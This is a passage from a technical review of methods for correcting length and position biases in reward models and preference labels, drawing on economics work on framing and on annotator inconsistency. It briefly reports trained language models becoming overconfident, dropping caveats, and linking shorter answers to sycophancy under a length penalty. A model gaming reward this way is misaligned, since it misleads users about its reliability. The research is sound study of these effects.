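An observer using the default model could end up giving the true rewards a lower probability than it did before watching anything. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice another one. The observer concludes that the other reward can't be much larger than the nearby one.

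Preference labels can mislead in the same way. With enough labels, an analyst whose model omits a length bias can become almost certain that the worse response is better. Ignoring the labels and giving even odds would be more accurate.

The observer often did much better than with the default when it knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong. It also did better with the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as assuming that people discount the future steeply when they plan only a few steps ahead. This is encouraging for corrections with an uncertain c, but Chan and colleagues designed the biases and so knew which type to assume, whereas developers don't know in advance how much of a preference for length is a bias.

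"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" shows that, surprisingly, biased behavior can be more informative than rational behavior if the observer models the bias correctly. The same can happen with pairwise labels. If one response is better by 2 in log-odds, unbiased annotators choose it 88% of the time. If a known bias adds 2 to the other response, annotators choose each response half the time, and each label gives about 2.4 times as much information about the gap in quality. But any error in the assumed size of the bias causes an equal error in the estimated gap.

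### Overcorrection on human labels

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested two length corrections on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions. One balanced the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. The other was ODIN, the method with separate heads for length and quality. The paper also tested its own method, which learns from each prompt how much weight to give length. It measured how often each reward model disagreed with people, separately for pairs in which people chose the shorter response and for the rest.

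| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures when people chose the longer response | Failures when people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN both lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on pairs where people had chosen the longer response. Bu and colleagues conclude that these corrections removed a preference for longer responses that is justified for some questions. They argue that people want detail when they ask for a simple explanation of something complicated, but not when they ask a narrow factual question.

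The failure rates alone don't establish this. Any method that stops rewarding length will tend to do worse on pairs where people chose the longer response and better on the others. The researchers also divided the pairs by which response people chose, not by whether the question needed a long answer. The figures imply that people chose the longer response in about 59% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer one would be about as accurate as either correction. If part of people's preference for longer responses was a bias, even a good correction could lower accuracy on these labels.

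The language models trained with each reward provide better evidence. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a language model trained on the ordinary reward. The model trained with balanced data won 25% of the comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers were less than half as long as the ordinary-reward model's and 37% shorter than before reinforcement learning, so it had probably become too brief. The model trained with ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, so these results are only moderate evidence of overcorrection.

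The model trained with the adaptive method won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. But the method learns its weights from the same preference labels, so the weights reflect how much length influenced people's choices on similar prompts, whether or not it should have. The method also improved accuracy with only some base models, and was slightly less accurate than ordinary training with Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B.

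### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward was its score from a Skywork reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. The training was repeated four times at each penalty setting.

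| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

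The researchers' explanation is similar to the example with the caveat. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A language model that drops its caveats therefore avoids some of the penalty and gains reward for sounding confident.

This explains the 4-point rise in confidence better than the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may be wrong more often because they leave out intermediate facts, even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. The researchers also chose the penalties without estimating the reward model's length bias, so the largest penalty may have overcorrected. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that ignores confidence would help separate these explanations.

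Length was similarly linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that a language-model judge classified as taking the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore make a model more sycophantic. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically clear effect on sycophancy, so a link between two attributes doesn't guarantee that correcting one will change the other.

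### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

The researchers classify a correction by comparing a language model trained with the uncorrected reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether the average true reward of the answers changed, and whether any other attribute that shouldn't count as quality also changed.

| Change in true reward | Other attributes stay the same | Another attribute changes |
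|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response, because training leads the language model to write different responses. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training with a reward R gives each response y a probability proportional to

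(starting model's probability of y) × exp(R(y)/β).

The outcome therefore depends on what the starting model tends to write, which a fixed test set doesn't show.

In the proof, each response has a numerical length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds up all three attributes and the correction removes length from that sum. The starting model's responses follow a bell curve in each attribute, and the attributes may be correlated. Removing length from the reward changes each attribute's average by −Cov(attribute, length)/β. The table gives four examples with β = 1.

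| Covariance of quality with length | Covariance of confidence with length | Change in true reward | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test responses, so any benchmark score is also the same. Only the starting model differs. When that model's longer answers tend to be better, a reward that favors length also raises quality, and removing the length bonus loses that benefit.

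The theorem shows that benchmark scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. It also relies on test responses that don't come from the starting model. If they did, a developer who knew their true rewards could in principle reweight them with the formula above and predict the result of training. The classification is also strict, because it counts any change in another attribute, even a drop in the language model's overconfidence, as substitution or contamination.

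### What published work has measured

A review of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning found none that reported enough evidence to establish success under this classification. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the review's own retests. Twelve others tested the trained language model's outputs and reported an improvement, but didn't measure other attributes that might have changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction changed the true reward of the trained model's outputs. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model had become.

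These figures show a lack of evidence, but many of the corrections may have worked. The researchers retested two methods, and one of them, removing the verbosity direction, still raised true reward with four of five reward models.

The other retest examined the curve-based method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The corrected rewards had a near-zero correlation with length across prompts, which would normally count as success. When the researchers used these rewards to choose the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others. With one reward model, accuracy on math questions fell by 3.6 points.

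### Testing after optimization

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a correction on the answers that the reward model leads to. A developer would

1. use the uncorrected and corrected reward models separately, either to choose the best of several answers or in a short run of reinforcement learning,
2. compare the true reward of the resulting answers, along with their length, confidence and sycophancy,
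3. repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and
4. if true reward doesn't improve, try the correction at partial strength.

The developer should also report how the correction changes the spread of the scores, which affects training but not ranking accuracy.

The fourth step helps to identify the mistake. In the opening example, subtracting 0.8 was too much, but three eighths of that correction would have been exactly right. If the length bonus had reflected real quality, every partial correction would have done harm. So when no strength of correction improves the result, the researchers take this as a sign that the correction removes something valuable. This inference can be wrong. In the last two rows of the table above, length has no value of its own, but removing any share of its bonus still lowers true reward because the starting model's longer answers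 are better. The test can therefore show that a correction isn't worth using, but not why.

The researchers also recommend estimating the correction on data from different annotators, such as people and language models. In one simulation, the length bias followed a curve but the correction was linear. The correction subtracted 1.0 per unit of length when estimated on one test set and added 1.4 when estimated on a set of shorter responses. After training, the first correction had lowered true reward and the second had raised it, although the reward model and the starting model were the same.

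They prove that measuring true reward and the other attributes after training is enough to classify the outcome. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but true reward is hard to measure. TriviaQA questions have known answers, while most prompts don't, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases could approve a harmful correction. A good result covers only the attributes the developer measured.

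### When an imperfect correction is better than none

Using no correction amounts to assuming that there is no bias. Suppose length is the only bias, its effect is linear with true coefficient c, and the developer subtracts an estimate ĉ. For two responses whose lengths differ by d, the correction changes the error in the reward gap from c·d to (c − ĉ)·d. This makes every gap more accurate if ĉ has the same sign as c and is less than twice c in size. In the opening example, the developer subtracted 0.8, which exceeded the limit of 0.6. Someone who is confident that c lies between 0.2 and 0.8 can subtract 0.4 without making any gap less accurate.

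This margin is a strong reason to correct position bias, because all of κ is bias and an estimate that is wrong by half will still improve the reward.

The case is weaker for length, because c includes only the part of the length effect that is bias. Suppose apparent quality rises by 0.5 per hundred words, with 0.4 coming from useful content and 0.1 from bias. Subtracting more than 0.2 then does harm, and residualization would subtract the full 0.5. A similar overcorrection probably explains the SummEval result.

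More accurate gaps don't guarantee a better ranking. If c is 0.3 and the developer subtracts 0.5, every gap becomes more accurate. But when two responses differ in length by 100 words, the corrected reward ranks them wrongly if the longer one is better by less than 0.2. The correction fixes the ranking when the shorter one is better by less than 0.3. If the first kind of pair is more common than the second, ranking errors increase.

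A large bias leaves more room for error. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports larger gains for strongly biased reward models and only slight changes for weakly biased ones. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations.

The margin also holds only if there is a single bias. In the example with the caveat, removing the exact length bonus changed the error in the gap from +0.1 to −0.5. The margin also applies only to responses like those used to estimate c. A coefficient estimated on answers of 200 to 400 words may be wrong for the 100-word answers that a length penalty encourages, and the developer may have no labels for answers that short.

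## Bounds and other options when no bias model can be trusted

A developer who doesn't trust any model of a bias can still look for conclusions that don't depend on one. Some rankings hold in every display, or for every plausible size of the bias, but others stay undecided.

### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion for ranking options when people's choices change with irrelevant details. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Suppose an annotator sees a pair of responses in both orders. If response A wins both times, it ranks above B. If whichever response comes first wins both times, A and B are left unranked. Applying the criterion doesn't require an estimate of position bias.

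If a person picks an option from a set in any frame the analyst accepts, the criterion ranks nothing else in that set above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs. They also allow the analyst to exclude frames that confuse or manipulate people, but want the reasons stated openly. For preference labels, this could mean dropping judgments that people made in two seconds.

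They also prove that the criterion never ranks options in a circle, but pairwise labels don't meet the conditions for this. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. If they choose a when all three are available, then a and c have each been chosen when the other was available, so the criterion leaves them unranked, which breaks the circle. A dataset that contains only pairs lacks the three-way choice, so the criterion still ranks the options in a circle.

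To decide what counts as a frame, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so color belongs to the car. If a developer picked a response for the reader, the response would keep its length but would no longer be first or second on a screen. Position is therefore a frame, while length belongs to the response, so any preference for longer responses counts in full under the criterion.

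The criterion is difficult to apply to real labels because annotators' choices vary even when the display stays the same. With a reward gap of 2 and no position bias, they choose the better response 88% of the time, so the chance that they choose it in all ten labels is 28%. Collecting more labels therefore leaves fewer pairs ranked. Requiring a majority in each display would avoid this, but that is a different criterion and can fail, as the next example shows.

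Manzini and Mariotti argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* that analysts should work from a model instead. One reason to agree is that the model-free criterion cannot rank options when the frame changes the choice between them, and those are the choices that need correcting. Agreement across frames can also mislead, as in Rubinstein and Salant's example of a person whose two rankings may both reflect the same mistake.

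### Annotators whose choice survives a swap

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make stronger assumptions than Bernheim and Rangel but don't need a full model of behavior. Their method works even if each person chooses only once, in one frame.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns annotators to one of two display orders, and 70% choose response A when it comes first but only 50% when it comes second. If some annotators favor whichever response comes first and none favor whichever comes second, anyone who chooses A when it is second would also choose it when it is first. So 50% of annotators would choose A in either order. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when A is first would choose B in either order. The remaining 20% choose whichever response comes first. The developer knows these shares but not which group each annotator belongs to.

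How many annotators truly prefer A depends on what the developer is willing to assume.

| Share preferring A | Whom it describes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | All annotators | Order pulls only toward the first response |
| 62.5% | Annotators who don't switch | The same |
| 62.5% | All annotators | The same, and switchers have the same preferences as everyone else |
| 60.4% | All annotators | Order adds a constant κ to the log-odds for the first response |
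| 20–100% | All annotators | Order may pull people in either direction |

Every row also assumes that the order doesn't change what people prefer. All rows except the logit row further assume that a choice reveals a true preference if it stays the same when the order is swapped.

The range in the first row comes from the switchers. If they all prefer B, only the 50% who always choose A prefer A, and if they all prefer A, the share rises to 70%. Among the 80% who don't switch, 50/80, or 62.5%, prefer A.

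The logit model averages the two log-odds, 0.85 and 0, to get 0.42, which corresponds to 60.4%. One interpretation is that each annotator has a fixed lead for A, and these leads follow a logistic distribution centered at 0.42. Being shown first also adds 0.42 to a response's lead, so the switchers are the annotators whose lead for A is between -0.42 and 0.42. They are close to indifferent, and only 52% of them prefer A, which brings the overall share below 62.5%.

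The last row drops the assumption that order biases all annotators in the same direction. In the extreme case, 20% of annotators always choose A, nobody always chooses B, 50% always choose the first response and 30% always choose the second. This produces the same 70% and 50%. If everyone who switches prefers B, only 20% prefer A, although A got at least half the choices in both orders. Goldin and Reck note that a majority can even prefer the option that loses in every frame. For a pool of different language models, the assumption is clearly wrong, since Koo and colleagues found strong biases toward each position.

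Random error can also make the bounds wrong. Suppose every annotator favors A by the same 0.42, but random error affects each choice separately. The true share preferring A is then 100%, which is outside the 50–70% range, because the analysis counts anyone who would choose B twice by chance as truly preferring B. People often contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison, so this problem matters for close pairs, and the bounds are more believable for lopsided ones.

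### Learning more about the switchers

Goldin and Reck show that, if their basic assumptions hold, the details of a behavioral model matter only if they affect the link between what people prefer and whether they switch. They suggest two ways to learn about that link.

The first is to divide annotators into groups. Suppose half are experts and half are novices. Experts choose A 85% of the time when it is first and 80% when it is second, while novices choose it 55% and 20% of the time. The combined figures are still 70% and 50%. Among those who don't switch, 84% of experts and 31% of novices prefer A. If the switchers in each group have the same preferences as the rest of that group, the overall share is 57.5%. The earlier 62.5% gave experts too much weight because they switch less often than novices.

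The second is to change how susceptible people are to the frame without changing what they prefer. Suppose the developer gives some annotators more time, and they choose A 66% of the time when it is first and 56% when it is second. The share who always choose A has risen from 50% to 56%, and the share who always choose B from 30% to 34%. So among the people who stopped switching, 60% prefer A. The range for the share of all annotators who prefer A also narrows to 56–66%.

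This requires that extra time makes nobody more susceptible to order and that it affects only susceptibility. The second requirement is doubtful for preference labels, because someone with more time may find a factual error and change their mind about which response is better.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to enrollment in a workplace pension and found that employees' preferences were strongly related to how sensitive they were to the default option. We therefore shouldn't assume that switchers resemble everyone else.

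### Varying the length coefficient

None of this removes a length bias, because an annotator who favors long responses will do so in both orders. Goldin and Reck say their approach fails when people make the same mistake in every frame. For length, the developer can instead consider a range of values for the coefficient c.

Economists face the same difficulty when they judge policies for people who make mistakes. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) criticize researchers who claim to know the best policy when the data fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes. They describe a result that shows how little can be concluded from the data alone. To adapt it to responses, suppose a short answer is acceptable for 60% of prompts and a long one for 70%. If annotators choose between them, the chosen answer could be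 acceptable for 30% to 100% of prompts, depending on how well they choose. Always giving the long answer would achieve 70%, so without assumptions about the annotators, the developer can't tell whether asking them helps.

Sensitivity analysis assumes a plausible range for c, which is a weaker assumption than a single estimate. The developer subtracts the length bonus at each value in the range and keeps only the rankings that never change. If the length term is linear, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the corrected gap between two responses changes at a constant rate as c increases.

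The next table applies this to the four responses used earlier to compare length penalties. Their apparent qualities are 0.3, 1.6, 1.7 and 2.6, and their lengths are 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. In each pair, the longer response has the higher apparent quality. Values of c are per hundred words.

| Pair | Lead of the longer response | Value of c that makes them equal | Better response if c is 0 to 0.6 | Better response if c is 0.2 to 0.4 |
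|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.30 | B | B |
| A and C | 1.4 | 0.70 | C | C |
| A and D | 2.3 | 0.77 | D | D |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.10 | Undecided | B |
| B and D | 1.0 | 0.50 | Undecided | D |
| C and D | 0.9 | 0.90 | D | D |

The wide range settles four of the six pairs. The narrow one settles all six and gives the ranking D, B, C, A, which is correct for the true c of 0.3. To get this ranking, the developer only needed to know that c was between 0.2 and 0.4.

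This works much like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. They show that if a person's choices in each frame follow a consistent ranking, and every set of options can appear in every frame, the criterion keeps exactly the comparisons that all those rankings share. Here the rankings come from different values of c instead of different frames. Because each value gives a complete ranking, the comparisons they share can't form a cycle.

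The developer can base the range on an estimate from paired renderings, and should widen it if the longer versions may be slightly better or if the added text differs from what usually makes responses longer. The range should include negative values if annotators may be penalizing length. If the range leaves out the true value, a ranking can be wrong even when it holds across the whole range. For example, if the true c were 0.8, A would be better than D, although D ranks higher throughout both ranges in the table. If the effect of a second attribute, such as the number of bullet points, is also uncertain, the developer has to check all four combinations of the extreme values, and more pairs are usually left undecided.

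Sometimes the developer has to choose one response even though the ranking is undecided. With c between 0 and 0.6, either B or D could be the best of the four. D is the safer choice because the loss from choosing it is at most 0.2 if B is better, while the loss from choosing B can be 1.0 if D is better.

Using the surviving rankings to train a reward model is harder. If the range contains no negative values, a correction can only help the shorter response, so every pair in which the shorter response was already ahead remains, while pairs in which the longer one was narrowly ahead drop out. Training only on the remaining pairs would teach the reward model to favor shorter responses, which could overcorrect. A better use of the analysis is to send the undecided pairs to trusted annotators. No published test of this approach on reward models seems to exist, so it is unclear how many pairs a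 realistic range would leave undecided.

### Labels without a stable preference

Sensitivity analysis and Goldin and Reck's method both assume that annotators have underlying preferences. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't reflect any. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then gave nearly unrelated answers when asked again months later. It calls such answers "non-attitudes". In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Someone might rate a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity highly for being balanced, then later rate it poorly for being evasive.

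They looked for both in two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated responses from language models, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

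We can't tell from these figures how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. Eighteen of them involved greetings and similar exchanges, possibly because people often retype those word for word. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain. It was 19.9% among 683 similar pairs in the main analysis, but 54.9% among about 44,000 pairs in a check with the same thresholds.

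In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that only one researcher had judged equivalent, 70.8% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some of the wording differences within pairs could matter to a careful reader.

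Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more inconsistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Filtering them out changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages. This analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who noticed real differences in harm within a theme would also score as inconsistent, so a high score is weak evidence that the filtered annotators had no preference.

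A separate framing survey is too small to add much. It had 15 participants and two pairs of reworded harm prompts, only one of which showed a statistically clear effect. The 13% of participants reported to have changed their ratings by at least 15 points is only two people. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points for the two pairs.

The main reply is that people often do have stable preferences when responses clearly differ in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many comparisons of concrete responses, and say their concern is greatest for ambiguous questions and questions about values. Some of their results also support the reply. When the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than another, only 7.9% of ratings reversed the order by more than 15 points. For most annotators, ratings within a theme also varied less than random sets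 of their ratings did.

This support is indirect because both datasets contain ratings, and a person can use the scale differently from day to day but still choose the same response each time. Annotators can also change their answers even when a response's quality is clear. One annotator gave a 47 to a response that merely repeated the prompt and later gave it a 1, probably because they hadn't read it carefully the first time.

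For pairwise labels, the harm depends on what people do when they have no preference. If they choose at random, they only shrink the estimated gaps. If they choose the longer response, they create what looks like a real preference for length, and they would pass a repeat test by making the same choice each time. If they choose the first response, they are the switchers in the 70/50 example. Goldin and Reck point out that anyone who thinks switchers have no meaningful preference can stop at the 62.5% among consistent choosers, since on that view there is no true share for the whole population.

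Repeating questions can still reveal some unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but if an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank annotators by reliability.

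Labels will also often disagree when two responses are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent labels of the same pair agree only 53% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, compared with 91% when it is 3. Repeating pairs where trusted annotators see a large difference in quality is therefore a better test of whether an annotator has stable preferences.
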